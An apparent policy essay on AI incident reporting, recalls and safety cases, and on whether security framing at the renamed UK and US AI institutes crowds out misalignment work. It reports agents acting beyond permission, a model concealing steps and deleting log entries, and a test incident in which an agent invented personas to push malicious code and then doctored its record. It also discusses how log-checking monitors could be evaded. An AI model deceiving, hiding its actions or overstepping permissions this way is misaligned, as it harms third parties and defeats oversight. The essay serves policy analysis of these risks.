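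Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system of this kind for AI, although mature high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses. According to Arab48, the Observatory also wants companies to disclose near misses. Such a system might catch incidents like the one about six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, when OpenAI staff saw an agent reach the internet without permission. An outside body that received similar reports from several developers might have recognised a pattern sooner than one company's on-call staff.

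Aviation's immunity would need changes to work for AI. Pilots mainly fear losing their licences, and the regulator can promise not to suspend those licences. AI developers also fear lawsuits from victims and the loss of customers, and a regulator's promise not to fine them would not prevent either. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a proposal by Chatzipanagiotis to separate reporting from liability under the EU's AI Act and to set up independent investigation authorities, as in aviation. Even if courts could not use the report as evidence, a victim could still sue using other records. As in aviation, the protection should not cover deliberate violations.

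It also matters who runs the system. Pilots send their reports to NASA, which cannot punish them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* treats the choice between a regulator and another agency as one of the main design questions. A body such as CAISI, which tests models but does not license them, could receive AI reports in the way NASA receives pilots' reports, but it would still need a way to alert agencies with the power to act.

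### Required follow-up studies

A signal about destructive actions should lead to a study that measures their rate and tests possible causes. Since 2007 the FDA has been able to require manufacturers to run similar studies of drugs already on sale. Reports alone are often insufficient, as the case of the painkiller Vioxx shows. Heart attacks are common among older patients, so a doctor whose patient had one while taking Vioxx had little reason to suspect the drug. Merck withdrew it in 2004, after five years on the market, when a placebo-controlled trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

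An AI developer could run a similar study much faster. A regulator that had received the 20 reports about model X could order X's developer to examine a random sample of programming tasks and estimate the rate of destructive actions. To investigate the cause, the developer could randomly assign new tasks to X or its previous version, with the same instructions and permissions. If X destroyed more files, the change in model would probably be the cause. Both versions would need protected copies of the files to avoid putting customers' data at risk.

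Such studies need logs that the model cannot alter and a method that people outside the company can check. Customers' privacy also limits what the developer can read. The studies help less with finding A, because the regulator already knows the model has the capability. A follow-up could show whether criminals are using the capability and how well the safeguards hold, but the results might arrive too late.

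### Recall powers

A regulator that finds a serious problem needs the power to act if the developer won't. US agencies can order recalls of some products, including cars with safety defects. A comparable power over AI would work well for a model that runs only on its developer's computers. OpenAI, for example, withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o in about a day. A recall order would not remove copies of a model whose weights are public.

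According to Sentinel, a group of forecasters, two members of the US House have introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model after a "loss of control" incident. The Observatory has asked the British government for emergency powers that could include temporary restrictions on some AI services. Both proposals are for responding to incidents, so they might not help with a dangerous capability that nobody has used yet.

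In June, the government used export controls to suspend Claude Fable 5, which was in effect an improvised recall, and the evidence for it remained in dispute. A proper recall law could require the government to share its evidence with the developer and allow a quick appeal. It could also offer narrower measures, as when a drug regulator restricts a medicine to certain patients. If X deletes too many files, the regulator could require a person's approval for each deletion and leave X's other functions available.

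### Safety cases

The alternative to waiting for harm is to make developers show in advance that the risk is acceptable. Congress took this step for drugs in 1938, requiring manufacturers to provide evidence of safety before selling them, after more than 100 people died from Elixir Sulfanilamide, which its maker had sold without safety testing. Adverse-event reporting now covers harms that the checks before sale miss.

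In other industries, companies often present such evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For finding A, the developer would have to support at least one of three claims: that the model cannot find and exploit serious flaws, that its safeguards keep attackers from using the ability, or that defenders are ready for it. Testers have already disproved the first claim. A regulator could examine the other two before release, when the developer can still delay the model or keep its weights private. A safety case therefore suits finding A much better than any system that starts with an incident.

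For finding B, the developer might argue that concealment occurs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 office tasks and that a person checks every payment. If the evidence covered only office work, the approval could exclude payments or programming until the developer had tested those too.

A safety case can also create false confidence, because the people who write it usually want to conclude that the system is safe. Britain's Ministry of Defence had a safety case for its Nimrod patrol aircraft when one caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the case had missed serious dangers and that its authors had assumed the aircraft was safe. An AI regulator would also have to rely on less mature science. It would need experts who could challenge the developer's claims, and full access to the test results, including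 unfavourable ones.

Reports after release could help expose a bad safety case if the developer has made specific claims. For example, if the developer said that a model would take destructive actions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks, and a follow-up study found a rate of 1 in 1,000, the regulator could suspend the model's approval without first proving what went wrong in training.

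## Whether security framing crowds out concern about misalignment

A regulator can judge a safety case for finding B only if it has staff who study how models behave when nobody is attacking them. The obvious places to find them are the British and American governments' AI institutes, but both governments removed "safety" from the institutes' names in 2025. Critics see a wider shift towards security framing, which treats AI risk mainly as a matter of hostile actors, attacks and national security. They fear that this framing leaves less room for concern about misalignment.

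### What would count as crowding out

The claim that security framing crowds out concern about misalignment is testable only if it means that misalignment gets less money, testing, staff or law than it would without that framing. A fall in misalignment's share of spending does not prove this. Suppose an institute spends £20 million of a £100 million budget on misalignment. It then receives another £60 million on national security grounds and spends £4 million of it on misalignment. The share falls from 20 to 15 percent, but spending on misalignment rises by a fifth. Security framing has crowded out misalignment work only if the institute would otherwise have spent more than £24 million on it.

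Security framing could crowd out concern about misalignment in at least four ways. First, security specialists usually start from an attacker. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines AI security as resilience against intentional attacks, and analyses it in terms of an asset, an adversary and a vulnerability the adversary can exploit. It puts misaligned objectives under AI safety. An institute that understood "security" in this sense would have no reason to look for finding B. Developers' reporting forms already have this gap. Longpre and colleagues compared four of them, and none accepted hazards.

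Agencies may also fund what they already know how to measure. A hacking exercise has a clear result, because the model either reaches the protected file or doesn't. Measuring a rare tendency to conceal takes thousands of runs, and the model may recognise the test. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* (May 2025) mentions more than 80 automated evaluations of hacking ability. Its main example for autonomous systems also measures a capability, using 50 tasks to test whether a model can copy itself across the internet.

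Secrecy is a third possibility. The agenda leaves out AISI's work on dual-use science and says some methods and objectives are too sensitive to publish. Withholding such details is reasonable for work on weapons. But if an agency handled finding B the same way, customers would not know to check the model's summaries, and outside researchers would lose evidence that the problem deserves funding.

Finally, officials may define success as blocking misuse. The US government lifted its controls on Claude Fable 5 after Anthropic trained a classifier to block a known bypass. A model could meet that standard and still delete its own log entries.

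Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, describe a mathematical difference behind this last mechanism. Let θ stand for a model's weights, x for an input and L for the resulting harm. The two fields then typically have different goals:

Safety: choose θ to minimise the average of L(θ, x), where x comes from ordinary use

Security: choose θ to minimise the maximum of L(θ, x), where an attacker picks x

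A failure that happens by accident once in a million uses may happen every time for an attacker who knows how to cause it. Security researchers therefore tend to dismiss a defence once a single attack gets past it.

For finding B, suppose a simple program compares the model's summaries with its logs and catches nine in ten omissions. If the model omits a step in 3 percent of runs, the program reduces unnoticed omissions in ordinary use to 0.3 percent of runs. It would still fail a worst-case test, because someone who knew which omissions it missed could get past it every time. Qi and colleagues warn that organisations focused on determined attackers may neglect inexpensive measures of this kind.

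They also give examples of the opposite bias, in which people focus on safety and overlook security. A 2023 technical report by Touvron and colleagues on one of Meta's Llama models uses the word "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, never about the security of AI. In 2014 the US Food and Drug Administration had to issue guidance telling medical device makers to consider cybersecurity, although it already had rules for managing safety risks. These examples suggest that people do overlook what a label leaves out, though here the label was safety rather than security.

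### The renamed institutes

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would focus on risks including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It also gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* calls the change a significant departure from the institute's original goal, set in 2023, of exploring all the risks of AI.

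Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said in the announcement that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Both men had an interest in playing down the change. But Kyle (2025) was more specific in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee ten days later. He assigned bias to other government programmes but explicitly kept misalignment as a concern, writing that the government could not ignore risks that might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users.

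The American change came in June 2025, when the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* says that CAISI will evaluate capabilities that may threaten national security, concentrating on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". CAISI will also look for covert, malicious behaviour, but the statement mentions this only for adversaries' AI systems. The statement does not prevent CAISI from testing an American model for concealment, but it gives CAISI little reason to do so.

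It is harder to say that security framing caused this. Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised to free innovators from them. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, sees a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness. If he is right, an administration that disliked regulation might have given misalignment low priority whatever it called the institute.

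FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology, judged instead that the institute's main role was "more or less the same". The institute's scope was already unsettled in 2024, when, according to Qi and colleagues, a federal advisory committee heard a dispute over how broadly the institute should define AI safety.

Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) goes further than Carvao. It describes AI security as protecting AI models, systems and infrastructure, and claims that both institutes now focus only on security risks. The British institute's publications and grants show that this claim is too strong.

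### What the British institute did next

AISI (2026) lists 45 blog posts published between 22 April 2025 and 20 April 2026. Sorting them by title and summary gives a rough picture of what AISI published in the year after the renaming.

| Main subject | Posts |
|---|---|
| Misalignment, or keeping control of models that might be misaligned | 7 |
| Hacking ability and cyber defence | 5 |
| Fraud and other crime | 3 |
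| Attacks on models and their safeguards | 6 |
| Agents that escape, copy themselves or learn about their test environment | 3 |
| Other subjects, including persuasion, testing methods and general news | 21 |

Posts on hacking, crime and attacks outnumbered posts on misalignment two to one, but work on misalignment continued. In November 2025 the institute's Red Team, which also studies jailbreaks, reported alignment tests of three Claude models, one of them not yet released. The counts do not show how much work was behind each post, and showing a change would require a similar count for the year before the renaming.

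The institute also kept separate staff for loss of control. AISI describes Control and Alignment teams that work against it, and a Safeguards team that works against misuse. Its website still listed alignment and control as research areas in June 2026.

The clearest evidence against crowding out is the Alignment Project, a grant fund that AISI launched with £15 million in July 2025, five months after the renaming. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* notes that the White House had called for similar funding a week earlier, so alignment research still had support in American policy too. By February 2026 the fund had grown to over £27 million and awarded its first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

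This figure includes money from outside the British government. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and the other backers included Microsoft, Anthropic, charitable funders and government bodies in Canada and Australia. AISI may have raised more for alignment than it could have spent alone, but one cannot tell from the total whether its own contribution rose or fell.

In February the government said a second round would open in the summer. By August, AISI's *The Alignment Project* said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though AISI expected to run other academic grants. It gave no reason. The money may have gone to security work, or AISI may have wanted to see results from the first 60 projects before paying for more.

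There is more evidence that the institute concentrates on the most severe kinds of misalignment. AISI's *Our priority research areas* asks applicants how to stop AI systems from taking actions that threaten "our collective security", and how to design systems that would not attempt them. The research agenda likewise refers to "severely misaligned actions", such as causing a catastrophe or permanently escaping human control. If a model hid a forbidden step in a few percent of office tasks, that would probably not count as severe, although research on severe cases might help explain it.

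Security framing may not be responsible for this focus on catastrophe. Lin and colleagues trace the field of AI safety to worries about superintelligent machines, long before governments took it up. Many alignment researchers would have put catastrophe ahead of problems in office work even if the field had still been called "AI safety".

### The US review and the state laws

The voluntary federal review of new models appears to focus mainly on hacking, which was the concern in all three public cases of 2026. Its framework is unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether it also covers misalignment. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved, and the decision was reportedly based on the company's own tests.

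If the federal reviewers do test dispositions, even a published heading such as "acts outside its instructions" would tell customers that somebody had looked.

State law has moved in the other direction. California's reporting law took effect after both renamings. That law and the two state laws modelled on it cover some deception and loss of control even when there is no outside attacker. Like AISI's grants, they concentrate on the most severe cases, but they are evidence against a general claim that lawmakers have stopped thinking about misalignment.

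### The argument over the two words

Qi and colleagues want risk managers to state both safety and security aims explicitly, and do not ask governments to choose between them. Different groups understand the words differently. A researcher may recommend "AI safety" rules and assume they cover attackers, while an official reads the same words as excluding them. Translation makes this worse, since Chinese and Russian each have a single word for both ideas. American funders have also treated the two as separate research areas. A National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems excluded work on defending them against adversaries, while DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, funded that work separately.

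On this view, an institute with "security" in its name could still study misalignment if its remit included it. Kyle's letter gives the British institute something close to that instruction, but Lutnick's statement does not give CAISI one.

Lin and colleagues want a sharper boundary, partly so that funders can decide how much to spend on each side. They illustrate it with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can add a checksum, a number computed from the message, so that the recipient will notice accidental errors. Someone who deliberately alters the message can recompute the checksum, so to detect tampering the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key.

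Finding B falls partly on each side of this boundary. Its cause is a flaw in training, which Lin and colleagues would call a safety problem. But a model that deletes log entries changes the record selectively, much as an attacker would, and the developer needs a log that the model cannot alter. If funders divided the work by cause, the people who understood the model's training might have no budget for secure logs, and those who built the logs might not see the model as a threat. Lin and colleagues recognise that each kind of failure can lead to the other and call for an integrated approach.

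Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object to how AI developers use both words. They work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. In their account, engineers call a system safe in a particular setting when its risk to people, the environment and critical assets is below a level that society has accepted. Some industrial standards give such levels as numbers. The strictest class they describe allows a safety function to fail 0.001 to 0.01 percent of the times it is needed, and the loosest allows 1 to 10 percent.

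Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have replaced this with vague talk of alignment and dangerous capabilities. In their account, the companies then choose their own thresholds and use a supposed arms race with China to justify putting unreliable models into military systems. Khlaaf and Myers West also criticise rhetoric that puts security threats ahead of safety hazards. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute, the AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) interpreted the British institute's partnership with a defence laboratory as a turn towards military use.

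They agree that something is being crowded out, but they think it is traditional safety engineering, and that concern about misalignment is partly responsible. They wrote in April 2025 that alignment measures relied on hypothetical scenarios and speculation about models' autonomy. The agent incidents of 2026 have weakened that objection. Their demand for thresholds still applies, since nobody has decided what rate of concealment is acceptable in an office assistant.

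Securitisation theory, developed in the 1990s by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and other international relations scholars, gives a more general account of what happens when an issue is called a security issue. They argued that an issue becomes a security issue when someone with authority presents it as a threat to the survival of something people value, and the audience accepts this. Leaders can then take measures that ordinary politics would not allow, such as acting in secret or without the usual debate. Wæver generally preferred to return issues to ordinary politics.

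The sudden suspension of Fable 5, on evidence that officials described only verbally, fits the theory better than either renaming does. But the theory doesn't imply that misalignment must get less attention. Someone can present misalignment itself as a security threat, as AISI did when it asked for research on risks to collective security. The theory would then predict more money and urgency for work on misalignment, along with more secrecy.

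### An incident during a hacking test

In August 2026 AISI disclosed an incident that supports both sides of the argument. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve challenges on simulated networks. The testers wanted to know what a capable attacker could do with the models, so they allowed internet access and switched off the developers' hacking classifiers. In 10 runs, agents acted against real people and organisations without permission. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol.

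In the worst case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI says the attempts failed and that it has found no resulting real-world harm.

Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. Some runs had faulty instructions that led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the intended limits, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed. AISI cannot say when the agent understood that its targets were real. The 10 runs were not independent, because later agents found and used accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left on GitHub.

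The set-up shows how people can miss misalignment when they assume the threat is an outside attacker. AISI had planned for what a person might do with the model, but had no monitoring designed to catch the model acting on its own during a run. It had not told the agents to leave third parties alone, because it had been unclear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. It also admits it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved.

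Yet a security team caught the problem on 28 July, when its general monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI is now analysing the incident from both cybersecurity and alignment perspectives, and checking past tests for similar behaviour. Schneier (2026) brought the report to a security audience in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, using his own term for such conduct, "genie behavior". Together with the break-ins by OpenAI's agents, the incident made misalignment a practical concern for people who defend computer networks.

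Supporters of security framing can also point to the institute's resources. AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff, priority access to leading models, and the largest government team working on AI safety and security. It needed that access to run these tests. However, it built much of this capacity before it was renamed, so its size is not evidence that adopting the word "security" increased its funding.

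The remedies were also mostly about security. AISI promised tighter network controls and monitoring during runs, and advised other organisations to improve their ordinary cyber defences. These are sensible mitigations, and a testing institute cannot retrain Anthropic's model. But if developers and governments do nothing more, the tendency will remain, as it did when OpenAI patched its test environment before the Hugging Face break-in.

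### Data that could settle the question

The scholarly works above offer definitions, examples and interpretations of policy, but none measures how much money or attention security framing has taken from misalignment. The public record of the two institutes does not show this either, because it lacks comparable figures from before and after the renamings.

The most useful data would be each institute's yearly spending, staff and computing time from 2023 onwards, divided between work on misuse and work on misalignment. Researchers would have to classify the projects by content, without seeing their dates or official labels. Otherwise an institute that renamed an alignment project "control" or "security" could appear to have cut its alignment work.

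They could then compare the renamed institutes with similar bodies that kept "safety" in their names, such as those in Canada and Australia. If spending on misalignment rose by 20 percent at the renamed institutes and 50 percent at the others, that would be some evidence of crowding out. It would not be conclusive, because there are so few institutes and the governments that changed the names may have had other priorities regardless of the name.

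Records of decisions could help separate those explanations. Budget documents might show that officials rejected an alignment project because it did not count as security, or approved one because it did. Researchers could also track how agencies respond to individual findings. If agencies acted on new jailbreaks within days but left equally serious reports of concealment for months, that would be evidence of crowding out, even if the alignment budget had grown.
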